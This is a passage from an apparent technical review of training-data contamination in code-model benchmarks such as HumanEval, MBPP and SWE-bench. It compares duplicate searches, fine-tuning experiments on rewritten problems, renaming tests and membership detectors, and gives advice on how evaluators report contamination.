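They also measured what each stage contributes. Without the standard rewriting, the average F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.72, and without the filter for trivial tasks it fell to 0.74. Using only similarity thresholds, with no language model to judge the pairs, reduced it to 0.37. Skipping the embedding filter barely changed the score (0.89) but raised the number of pairs the language model had to judge from 13,489 to 171,654, and the cost from $129 to $1,636.

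That is about one cent per pair. Zhou and colleagues count 12 million Python files in StarCoder's training data. Judging each file against all 164 HumanEval problems at that price would cost about $19 million, so a cheaper filter has to come first. TRACER also needs a written task to compare, which fine-tuning examples usually have but ordinary source files often lack.

### What searches have found

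Three groups searched for HumanEval in overlapping collections of public code, and their results differ by a factor of ten.

| Search | Training data | Share of HumanEval found |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, perfect text or syntax-tree match | The Stack, 60 GB of Python | 18.9% |
| Riddell and colleagues, same method | GitHub part of the Pile | 12.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, LLM Decontaminator | The Stack, 4 GB sample | 18.9% |
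| Yang and colleagues, same method | StarCoder data, 2.4 GB sample | 15.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, MinHash and manual checks | StarCoder data, all Python files | 1.8% |

Riddell and colleagues found 20.8% of MBPP's solutions in The Stack, while Zhou and colleagues found 0.4% of MBPP's problems. The difference is most likely due to the search method. Zhou and colleagues compared benchmark samples with whole training files and kept only pairs with a similarity above 0.7, so their search would miss most solutions inside longer files and most renamed copies. Their reviewers would accept renamed code as a duplicate, but saw only the pairs that MinHash had found. Riddell and colleagues' figure may also include short functions that match by coincidence.

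The number of copies a search finds also depends on the similarity threshold. Riddell and colleagues found a perfect match in The Stack for 18.9% of HumanEval problems, a match scoring above 90 for 39.6%, and a match scoring above 80 for 63.4%. The data had already been through a string-matching filter meant to remove HumanEval problems.

Zhou and colleagues studied 83 software engineering benchmarks in Python, Java and C or C++. MinHash flagged about 6,700 pairs, and reviewers confirmed 1,950. In one Java benchmark for code review, all 1,330 flagged pairs were false matches. The average leakage rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++.

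The Python average depends heavily on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small buggy programs. All 40 had leaked because the training data included a copy of the QuixBugs repository. The average for the other 35 Python benchmarks is about 2%. Rates were also high for BigCloneBench (55.7%) and SWE-bench Verified (10.6%), which asks models to fix real problems reported on GitHub. The 10.8% rate for APPS seems to be a misprint, because Zhou and colleagues report 108 leaked problems out of 10,000, which is 1.1%.

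Fine-tuning data often contains rewritten tasks, partly because language models generate much of it. Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval problems (12.8%) in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 generated examples. One of these problems is to sum the numbers from 1 to n. HumanEval's solution is `sum(range(n + 1))`, while CodeAlpaca's uses a loop, so CodeAlpaca's version is a Type-4 clone that an n-gram search of the code would miss.

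*ReMaRL* (2026) reports a similar case in KodCode, a newer training set. One of its tasks and a HumanEval problem both require a function called `select_words` that picks words by their number of consonants. The solutions differ, but both descriptions use the example "Mary had a little lamb". The researchers removed this task and set aside 156 suspicious rows in all, but warn that these include common exercises and uncertain matches.

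### What developers report

Several recent projects still rely on 13-grams. *daVinci-Dev*, which trains models for software engineering, used them to check for HumanEval and an extended version of it, and separately removed samples related to SWE-bench Verified. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) filtered its generated tasks against Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. *CIDR* also checked for versions of the benchmark solutions in other programming languages. A 13-gram filter is even more sensitive to renaming than the 10-gram search above. In `sum_n`, renaming either `i` or `total` removes every match.

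Outsiders often can't check whether a developer filtered the data. *ReMaRL* examined the code released with three earlier methods that used KodCode. One release had a data loader with no filter for benchmark overlap, and the other two included no loader for coding data.

Some current models were clearly trained on benchmark problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a new problem, then let them keep writing after their answer. Some wrote out other benchmark problems that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted a HumanEval problem as leaked only if the model reproduced both the description and the reference solution, ignoring capitalization and spacing. By this measure, 96.3% of the problems had leaked for ERNIE-5.5-Flash, 73.8% for MiMo-V2.5, 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.7% for Hy3-preview. The researchers want developers to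 publish decontamination reports as standard practice.

Even this test depends on the matching rule. For HumanEval+, which uses the same tasks with more tests, the rate for ERNIE-5.5-Flash was only 6.1%. Many HumanEval+ reference solutions are probably written differently, and the rule did not accept a different solution to the same task.

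## Do altered copies in the training data raise benchmark scores?

The error in a benchmark score from altered copies that every search misses depends on how many problems have such copies and how much each copy helps the model. If 40% of a benchmark's problems have missed copies, and each copy raises the model's chance of solving its problem by 20 percentage points, the score is 8 points too high. If each copy raises that chance by only one point, the error is 0.4 points, too small to notice on most benchmarks.

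A very large share of a benchmark's problems can have altered copies in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data for Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates". These are training items that teach a model enough to solve a benchmark problem, however different the wording. The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. Standard filters, applied together, removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates. How much the copies inflate scores therefore depends mainly on how much they help the model.

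### Training on a rewritten benchmark

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two CodeLlama models on altered versions of HumanEval. One version rephrased the problems in Python, and others translated them into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. The table gives the percentage of original HumanEval problems that each model then solved on its first attempt.

| Training material | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
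|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| The original benchmark | 100 | 100 |
| Rewritten in Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
| Translated into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| Translated into all five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

Training on the Python rewrites raised the smaller model's score about half as much as training on exact copies did. For the larger model it was 70% as much, enough to pass GPT-4's score of 67.0. Even the C versions produced about a fifth of the gain from exact copies.

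The models trained on nothing but the altered benchmark, so their exposure to it was far higher than in ordinary training. Because every problem had a copy in the training data, there were no unseen problems to use in measuring how much of the gain came from knowing particular answers and how much from practice with HumanEval's format.

### Holding back half of the problems

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* split MBPP into two halves of 210 problems, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on copies of one half, and tested it on the original problems from both. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers for the copies. The paper also tested the fine-tuned model on HumanEval to see whether any gain carried over to another benchmark.

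| Training material | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems, as expected if the model had memorised answers. Semantic duplicates helped both halves almost equally, and HumanEval rose even more than MBPP. The model seems to have learned something from them about writing short Python functions in general. Similar items that were not duplicates had little effect, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. The quality of Claude's answers might explain it, but the exact copies also came with answers from Claude and did not raise the HumanEval score.

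The MBPP figures have standard errors of about 3.4 points, so gains of 7 to 9 points could be partly due to chance. Olmo 3 had also trained on duplicates of every MBPP problem before the experiment, which could have hidden some of the difference between the halves.

A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given problem, then applied this rate to MuSR, a benchmark of written reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of half the puzzles. The table shows how many points higher each model scored after ten passes than the same model trained on clean data.

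| Model | Copied half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Again, scores rose by most of the same amount on puzzles that had no copy. The duplication rate is realistic for each puzzle, but duplicating 125 puzzles at once made 5% of the training data similar to MuSR. Part of Olmo's 11.4-point lead arose because the clean version got worse during training. On ZebraLogic, a third benchmark made up of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates raised scores by at most 2.3 points, and one heavily altered set lowered them by more than 8. The MuSR results therefore may not apply to code.

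### Exact copies compared with renamed ones

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, measured how changing names in code affects models' scores. From the published training data of LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, they selected 100 pairs of functions and descriptions for writing code from descriptions and 100 for summarising code. They then made a second version of each pair by changing parts of names, such as `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. The models scored 5.6% to 21.8% higher on the originals when writing code, and 6.5% to 18.4% higher when summarising it.

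The study treats the renamed versions as unseen, but the models had trained on clones of them, so a Type-2 rule would count them as contaminated too. The percentages therefore measure how much more an exact copy helps than a renamed one, and the full effect of contamination could be larger.

The researchers also checked whether the new names simply made the tasks harder. They tested the models on code from the training data, paired with descriptions they had written themselves, and the same kind of renaming made no significant difference. The advantage appeared only when the description and the code had occurred together in training, so a copy of a solution without its problem may matter less than a complete pair. However, each test had only 100 examples, so the study could have missed small effects. Its scores also measure overlap with a reference text, so a higher score could mean closer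 recall without a better program.

### Leaks between code datasets

Many older code models first train on a large general dataset and then on a smaller one for a particular task. Hernández López and colleagues found that 14% to 23% of the items in three task datasets had near-duplicates in CodeSearchNet, a common general dataset. In two others, the share was below 5%.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, each model on about 129,000 snippets. One model's training data included the 29,000 snippets that overlapped with the task datasets, and the other's had different snippets in their place. After fine-tuning both models on the task, the researchers compared them on the test items that had leaked into the first model's training data. The table gives the first model's lead on a 100-point scale. LoRA and prefix tuning take less compute than full fine-tuning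 because they leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of new ones.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Java into C# | 0.14 | 0.96 | 11.25 |
| Summarising Python | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| Summarising Java | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Searching for Python code | 0.73 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

All the leads from LoRA and prefix tuning are statistically significant. With full fine-tuning, only the leads for Java summaries and code search are significant, probably because updating every parameter overwrites some of the memorized data. Yang, Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small GPT-2 model. Contamination raised one of its code-generation scores by between 14% and 85% without fine-tuning, but the effect disappeared after fine-tuning on a large dataset.

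Observational evidence also comes from three public models, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder. As Hernández López and colleagues froze more of each model's layers during fine-tuning, scores fell further on unleaked test items than on leaked ones. This would be expected if the frozen layers had memorized the leaked code, though the two groups of items may also differ in difficulty.

The tool behind these results matches code by its names and literals, so most of the leaked copies must have kept their original names. The score leads therefore show the effect of light edits but provide little evidence about thorough renaming.

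### Low values on two suspected benchmarks

Researchers have long suspected that the training data of code models includes Defects4J, a collection of 854 real Java bugs, and CVEFixes, a collection of patches for published security flaws. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for signs of this in eight code models. They assumed that a small change to the input would make performance drop suddenly if a model relied on memory, and gradually if it had learned a general method.

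For tasks that start from code, they replaced more and more variable names with random ones, in five steps. For tasks that start from a written description, they paraphrased the description. If m₀ is the average performance on the original and m₁ to m₅ are the averages on the altered versions, the score is the largest fall between neighbouring versions:

sensitivity = max (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁)

For example, if performance goes 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.30, 0.28, 0.25, the sensitivity is 0.45.

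Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, 0.5 to 0.8 on other bug-fixing benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this material instead of memorising it.

However, low sensitivity is weak evidence of that. A model that scores 0.10 on every version has a sensitivity of zero, and so does one that gives the same answer whatever code it sees. The study also raises the possibility that a model trained on many copies of an item learns to tolerate small changes to it, so that renaming doesn't prevent recall. Models have probably been exposed to Defects4J anyway, since Hernández López and colleagues cite work that found a large overlap between Defects4J and The Stack.

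High sensitivity is also ambiguous because, as Djiré and colleagues acknowledge, it can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from memorisation. StarCoder's sensitivity reached about 0.8 on APPS but did not stand out on CodeContests, although they list both sets of programming problems as part of its training data.

### Rewriting the benchmark

If altered training data is hard to find, an evaluator can alter the benchmark instead and see whether the score falls. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a tool for this in *CODECLEANER*, with 11 ways to change Python code without changing its behaviour. They tested nine of them on 384 functions from The Stack. The table shows how far each change lowered the Min-20% score, averaged over four models. A negative value means the code became more familiar to the models.

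| Change | Fall in Min-20% score |
|---|---|
| Add a decorator, such as `@timing` | 0.502 |
| Replace names with synonyms | 0.348 |
| Switch naming style (`current_row` to `currentRow`) | 0.108 |
| Add unused parameters | 0.106 |
| Swap `for` and `while` loops | 0.073 |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 0.060 |
| Loop over positions instead of elements | −0.016 |
| Reorder conditions joined by `and` or `or` | −0.017 |
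| Standardise quotes, spacing and brackets | −0.049 |

The changes ranked in much the same order by perplexity on one of the models. The other two changes apply to whole classes. Shuffling a class's methods lowered the Min-20% score by 0.062, while copying in methods from a parent class raised it by 0.263.

Applying all the changes that work on single functions cut the average overlap with The Stack from 87% to 22%. Cao and colleagues measured overlap by matching 50-grams, which small edits easily break, so the drop shows that the rewritten code is harder to find. They present it as success in removing contamination, but the edits don't change what the model has memorized of the original. The result for decorators is similarly misleading because Min-20% averages over the least predictable tokens, so an unexpected `@timing` line can lower the score even if the model has memorized the rest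 of the function perfectly.

Benchmark scores give more direct evidence. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict the output of programs and changed only the names in the code. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers on 96 complex programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders (`var1`) | Look-alike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
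|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Scores fell in every case, although the programs behaved exactly as before. Le and colleagues argue that familiar names help a model retrieve memorised answers.

### Why the score falls

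Memorization is only one possible explanation when a model does worse on renamed code. A good name tells the reader what a variable is for, and a model may use that information even on code it has never seen. People use names this way too, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) cites research in which renaming made programmers perform significantly worse. Renamed code can also be harder to follow, especially if its variables are long strings of characters that look alike.

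The LiveCodeBench results suggest that these other explanations account for most of the drop. All four kinds of renaming remove the original names, so they should lower scores by similar amounts if lost memory were the main cause. But GPT-4o's score fell by 14.2 points with look-alike strings and only 0.6 with misleading names.

Le and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation by giving the programs new inputs with different correct outputs and counting how often a model answered with the old output. GPT-4o did this on 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These two models therefore seem to have memorised some outputs, and names help to trigger recall. But misleading names, which reduced the old answers most, reduced the two models' accuracy least. DeepSeek V3 never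 repeated an old LiveCodeBench output, yet its accuracy still fell by 7.5 points with look-alike strings.

A clean version of the same model, tested on both the original and the renamed benchmark, is the control that separates these explanations. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Original benchmark | Renamed benchmark | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Contaminated | 65 | 48 | 17 |

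The clean model was not trained on the benchmark, so its 6-point fall must come from the loss of helpful names or from harder code. The contaminated model, in the second row, falls 11 points further, and this difference is the part of its advantage that depends on the exact text. The other 4 points of its advantage remain after renaming. An evaluator with only the second row might wrongly attribute the whole 17-point fall to memorisation.

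*Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) compared scores for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small code model, with and without 20 passes of training on CRUXEval, a test of output prediction. When the benchmark was rewritten using one method, this training made almost no difference to the score. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) leaked parts of HumanEval or MBPP to several models. Their scores rose on the leaked benchmark and fell on the other one, but were not inflated on rewritten problems.

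Both studies contaminated the models with original problems. This test has the same weakness as SrDetection when a model was trained on a renamed copy. Renaming the benchmark again may not lower that model's score any more than it lowers a clean model's.

Outsiders rarely have a version of a commercial model that was trained without the benchmark. The closest substitute is to test the model on problems of similar style and difficulty that were written after its training ended, and to rename them in the same way. If renaming lowers scores on these problems as much as it does on the benchmark, the renaming itself explains the drop.

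### Contamination or ordinary learning?

Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation is flawed if a model scores higher because it trained on equivalent problems that were written differently. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts a benchmark as compromised if the model has already been exposed to closely related information that points to the right answer, including paraphrases, discussions and synthetic data. Yang and colleagues also count rewritten problems as contamination, because training on them can distort scores.

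Harder cases remain open. One maths problem asks for the combined ages of Emil's father and brother, and another with the same structure but different names and numbers asks for those of Alex and Allison. A model trained on one may memorise the steps but be unable to solve less similar problems. However, students also learn algebra from this kind of exercise, and passing a test with new numbers isn't usually considered cheating.

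*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* considers a stronger version of this objection. Developers may want to cover every common task in training, and a model trained on them all is useful even if it performs poorly on unfamiliar ones. The paper accepts this but argues that developers should then say so, because readers usually take a test score to mean performance on material kept out of training.

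Much of the dispute is about what a score should measure. Training on equivalent tasks makes a model more useful to someone who wants it to write routine Python functions, but it makes the score misleading to someone who wants to know how the model handles new problems. Experiments can show how far a gain extends to other tasks, but not which of these purposes the score should serve.

With exact copies of MBPP problems, scores hardly improved beyond the copied problems, so both sides should call the gain contamination. With semantic duplicates, scores also rose on the other half of MBPP and on HumanEval, which looks more like ordinary learning. The MuSR result falls in between. In a separate experiment with Olmo 3, training on duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles raised scores on both halves by about 20 points, but scores on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, barely moved. The paper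 calls this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark without getting better at related ones. If so, the MuSR score would overstate general reasoning even for puzzles that had no copy in the training data. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement.

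## How should an evaluator treat equivalent code?

An evaluator should decide which equivalent code counts as contamination before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the rule that gives the more convenient score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives similar advice for evaluations in general. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators specify why they are testing a model and exactly what they want to measure before they run anything.

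An evaluator can choose which tasks to exclude based on the purpose of the evaluation. If a company only wants to know whether a model can write the routine functions its programmers need, training on similar tasks is no problem, and the evaluator need only exclude exact and renamed copies. If the score is meant to show how the model handles unfamiliar problems, the evaluator should also exclude tasks that are functionally identical to ones in the training data, even when their solutions look different.

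For doubtful cases, *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) suggests asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have for a translated or reworded copy of a benchmark problem, but not for a similar exercise that someone wrote independently. This question is more useful for identifying the remedy than for defining equivalence, because an independently written exercise can raise the score just as much as a copy.

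### Reporting what a search finds

If the training data is open, the evaluator should search it and report each kind of match separately. The invented report below covers a benchmark of 200 problems, of which the model solved 120 (60%). It lists each problem once, under its closest match.

| Closest match in the training data | Problems | Solved | Score without this row and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
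| Exact or Type-1 copy | 10 | 9 | 58.4% |
| Type-2 copy | 10 | 8 | 57.2% |
| Type-3 copy | 20 | 15 | 55.0% |
| Same task, different code | 20 | 14 | 52.9% |
| Any match, but the task is trivial | 20 | 19 | 45.8% |
| No match found | 120 | 55 | – |

A reader who objects only to exact and renamed copies can use the 57.2% score, and one who objects to any non-trivial match can use 52.9%. Trivial tasks have their own row because finding them in training data proves little. Removing them lowers the score by 7 points, but an uncontaminated model would probably lose points too because these tasks are so easy. In tests of TRACER by Di and colleagues, the filter for trivial tasks removed 18.6% of the pairs the system had flagged.

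An evaluator should also report how much of the training data the search covered and how many candidates it checked, because a problem with no match found may still have a duplicate in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found that the closest training item was a semantic duplicate for 28.4% of Codeforces problems. When the search covered the 100 closest items in each training dataset, 75.9% of problems had at least one duplicate.

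Few developers disclose the training data needed for such a search. When Fu and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024, none of the developers had done so.

### Judging single problems with a detector

For a closed model, the evaluator may have only a membership detector. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems are contaminated and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, which gives 45 false alarms. At this false positive rate, ReCaLL flagged 28.1% of members in the CodeSnitch tests by Li and colleagues, so it would find about 28 contaminated problems. Only 28 of its 73 flags, or 38%, would be correct. Perplexity, which flagged 10.6% of members, would find about 11, and 19% of its flags would be correct. In general,

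share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of problems that are contaminated, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a problem is clean. ReCaLL would leave 927 problems unflagged, of which 72 would be contaminated, so the chance that an unflagged problem is contaminated falls only from 10% to 7.8%. With perplexity, it falls only to 9.5%. An evaluator could use the flags to decide which problems to inspect first, but they don't justify removing a particular problem or calling it clean.

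The odds get worse if the model trained on one version of a solution and the evaluator tests a renamed one. Li and colleagues don't report how many altered members a detector catches at a 5% false positive rate, but the AUC gives a rough estimate. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

t = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) + Φ⁻¹(f))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For perplexity's average AUC of 0.612, the formula gives 10.7%, close to the measured 10.6%. The table applies it to perplexity on StarCoder2-7B when only the contaminated problems have changed, so there are still 45 false alarms.

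| Contaminated problems shown to the detector | AUC | Estimated number found, out of 100 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.608 | 10.4 | 19% |
| Renamed | 0.548 | 7.0 | 13% |
| Renamed and rewritten | 0.466 | 3.9 | 8% |

In the last row, a flagged problem is less likely to be contaminated than one picked at random from the benchmark.

### Controls for a credible test

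Before relying on a detector, an evaluator should test it on code known to be in the training data and code known not to be. The best samples come from a random split made before training, which only the model's developer can arrange. An outsider can test the detector on a similar open model, but its error rates may differ on the closed model being evaluated.

The non-members should come from the same sources and period as the members. Li and colleagues advise researchers to report when they collected each group, because using newer non-members can by itself raise a detector's AUC. A word-count classifier is a useful check. If it separates the groups without access to the model, a good detector score may reflect differences in wording rather than memorization.

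The evaluator should apply any reformatting, renaming or rewriting equally to both groups. They should also choose the threshold on one set of samples and measure the error rates on another. Di and colleagues set TRACER's thresholds on 225 labelled pairs and ran the final test on 540 others.

The results also need uncertainty intervals. If a detector wrongly flags 15 of 300 non-members, the measured false positive rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 8%. With that interval, the share of ReCaLL's flags that are correct in the earlier example could be from 28% to 51%.

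Uncertainty intervals don't correct a biased comparison. Li and colleagues measured ReCaLL's lead over perplexity as 0.184, with a 95% interval from 0.178 to 0.189, yet ReCaLL had no lead when the non-members came from 2026. The interval accounted for chance variation in the choice of functions, but not for the effect of their age.

### Estimating contamination across a benchmark

An evaluator can avoid judging single problems by using the total number of flags. If the detector flags a share q of the benchmark, the estimated share of contaminated problems is

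π = (q − f) / (t − f)

With ReCaLL's rates, flagging 7.3% of the problems implies that 10% are contaminated. On a benchmark with 164 problems, like HumanEval, chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The estimate is also sensitive to errors in f, the false positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of clean problems and the evaluator assumes 5%, a clean benchmark will appear 13% contaminated.

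Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, designed a method for whole datasets called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It has four steps:

1. Measure the model's average log-probability for a sample x.
2. Put another random sample from the same dataset in front of x and measure x again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second.
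4. Repeat for every sample, and report the percentage for which the result is negative.

For example, if an extra problem makes 120 of HumanEval's 164 problems harder to predict, CoDeC's score is 73%. The idea is that an extra sample shows the model the style and format of an unfamiliar dataset. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the extra text may disrupt its recall. ReCaLL also adds a prefix, but it needs text known to be absent from the model's training data, whereas CoDeC uses samples from the dataset itself.

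### What CoDeC's 99.9% measures

CoDeC's reported AUC of 99.9% is the chance that a dataset from the training data scores higher than an unseen dataset. It doesn't measure how well the method identifies individual contaminated problems.

The two groups of datasets also contained different kinds of material. The training datasets included Wikipedia, scientific papers and GitHub code, while the unseen ones included benchmarks, a system log and older books that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had only recently added. On the same test, zlib reached 0.896, although it is a weak detector for single functions. Averaging over many samples strengthens a weak signal, but the differences between the datasets may also have raised the score.

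The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence because they compare the same dataset before and after training. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on individual datasets, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time. However, fine-tuning on a single dataset exposes a model to that data much more heavily than ordinary pretraining does. When they compared annual maths competitions from before and after the models' training cutoffs, the median score was only 5 to 15 points higher for the earlier years.

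CoDeC's score also rises when a model has trained on related data. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, had a high CoDeC score even on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on rephrased questions raised the score for the originals. This is useful to an evaluator who counts rewritten problems as contamination. But some benchmarks publish a separate training set, and CoDeC may not distinguish legitimate training on that set from a leak of the test set. The rephrasing experiments used prose, so they don't show how renaming code would affect the score.

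Formatting changes can hide a model's exposure to a text. Zawalski and colleagues found that adding labels or changing whitespace lowered scores even for training data. They recommend testing only the text that would have appeared in training, such as a question without its "Question:" label.

They treat scores above 80% as a strong warning, scores from 60% to 80% as ambiguous and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including one that can't have seen it, because a score can be high for reasons other than contamination. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset because it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a chat-style response. Small benchmarks also make scores less certain. In the HumanEval example, the 95% interval around 73% runs from about 66% to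 80%, which covers most of the ambiguous range.

An evaluator can also compare scores on two benchmarks instead of judging individual problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting scores on a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. An improvement on the main benchmark but not on the control would suggest shallow generalization.

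### New problems can have old solutions

Many evaluators try to prevent contamination by using problems written after the model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, for example, regularly adds new problems. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes this date filtering as a common response, although only 58 of the 177 papers it reviewed discussed contamination as a threat.

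A date limit rules out training on a new problem's text if the stated cutoff is accurate and covers any later fine-tuning, but the model may still have trained on an equivalent problem. Suppose a new contest asks how many cans are in a display whose rows contain 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n cans. The story is new, but `sum_n` already solves it. Angulo and colleagues call familiar templates like this "distributional" contamination and point out that neither a private test set nor a date limit prevents it. An evaluator should therefore search older public code and exercises for equivalents of a new problem before using it.

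Even on a new benchmark, agents can also find answers during the test by searching the web for solutions or finding the correct fix in a project's version history. Angulo and colleagues recommend recording these risks for every run, because they depend on what the model could access at the time.

Replacing a benchmark can introduce other faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

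### Reporting standards

Official guidance on contamination is recent and fairly general. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until 31 March 2026. The international network's guide builds on that draft and advises evaluators to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark. It warns that training on a benchmark's format, not just its content, can raise scores, and it suggests keeping questions or answers private.

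Angulo and colleagues propose a more detailed record to accompany each score. Its four fields cover:

- the groups of problems behind the score
- the effort spent on getting the best performance from the model
- the contamination controls
- whether the evaluator generated fresh versions of the problems

"Unknown" is a valid entry, which suits closed models because an evaluator often can't tell whether a problem was in their training data. The proposal came with an audit of 41 documents from AI organisations and researchers, none of which addressed all five of the proposal's contamination types. The two people who applied the audit often disagreed (median kappa 0.21), so its more detailed figures are rough.

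The proposal also covers tests that rewrite the benchmark. The evaluator should choose the edits before scoring, then report the original and altered scores with uncertainty intervals. A difference between the scores is evidence that the model relies on familiar patterns only if it exceeds chance variation, and even then it isn't proof.

Comparing results problem by problem can give a more precise estimate of the change in score. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 problems in their original form and 108 after renaming, because 20 go from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. The score falls by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11. If the evaluator treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the interval would run from about −4 to 16, and the fall could easily be due to chance.

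### Removing every equivalent or only exact copies

A strict evaluator would remove every problem with an equivalent in the training data, since any of them could inflate the score. For Olmo 3, this would remove all of MBPP and about three quarters of the Codeforces problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* also found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so the remaining test would be harder than the original.

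Removing problems that have equivalents in the training data can make a benchmark harder, and the resulting drop in score can look like evidence of contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and the model gains nothing from having seen equivalents. It solves 80% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, for a score of 60%. If the evaluator removes 45 easy problems and 10 hard ones, the score falls to 47%. Reporting easy and hard problems separately, or weighting them in their original proportions, removes this effect. Neither method helps if no easy problems remain, and the score is less certain when few problems are left.

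A lenient evaluator would remove only exact copies, which keeps the test large and representative but leaves most of the exposure in place. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tested standard filters on Codeforces and MBPP, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs the paper had found.

A reasonable compromise is to set trivial tasks apart, then base the main score on problems with no exact copy, renamed copy or functionally identical task in the training data. The evaluator can keep problems with only looser matches, such as shared logic, in the main score and report a second score without them. If the two scores differ substantially after adjusting for difficulty, the main score is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar problems. If too few problems remain for a useful second score, the evaluator needs new problems and should check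 those for older equivalents too.
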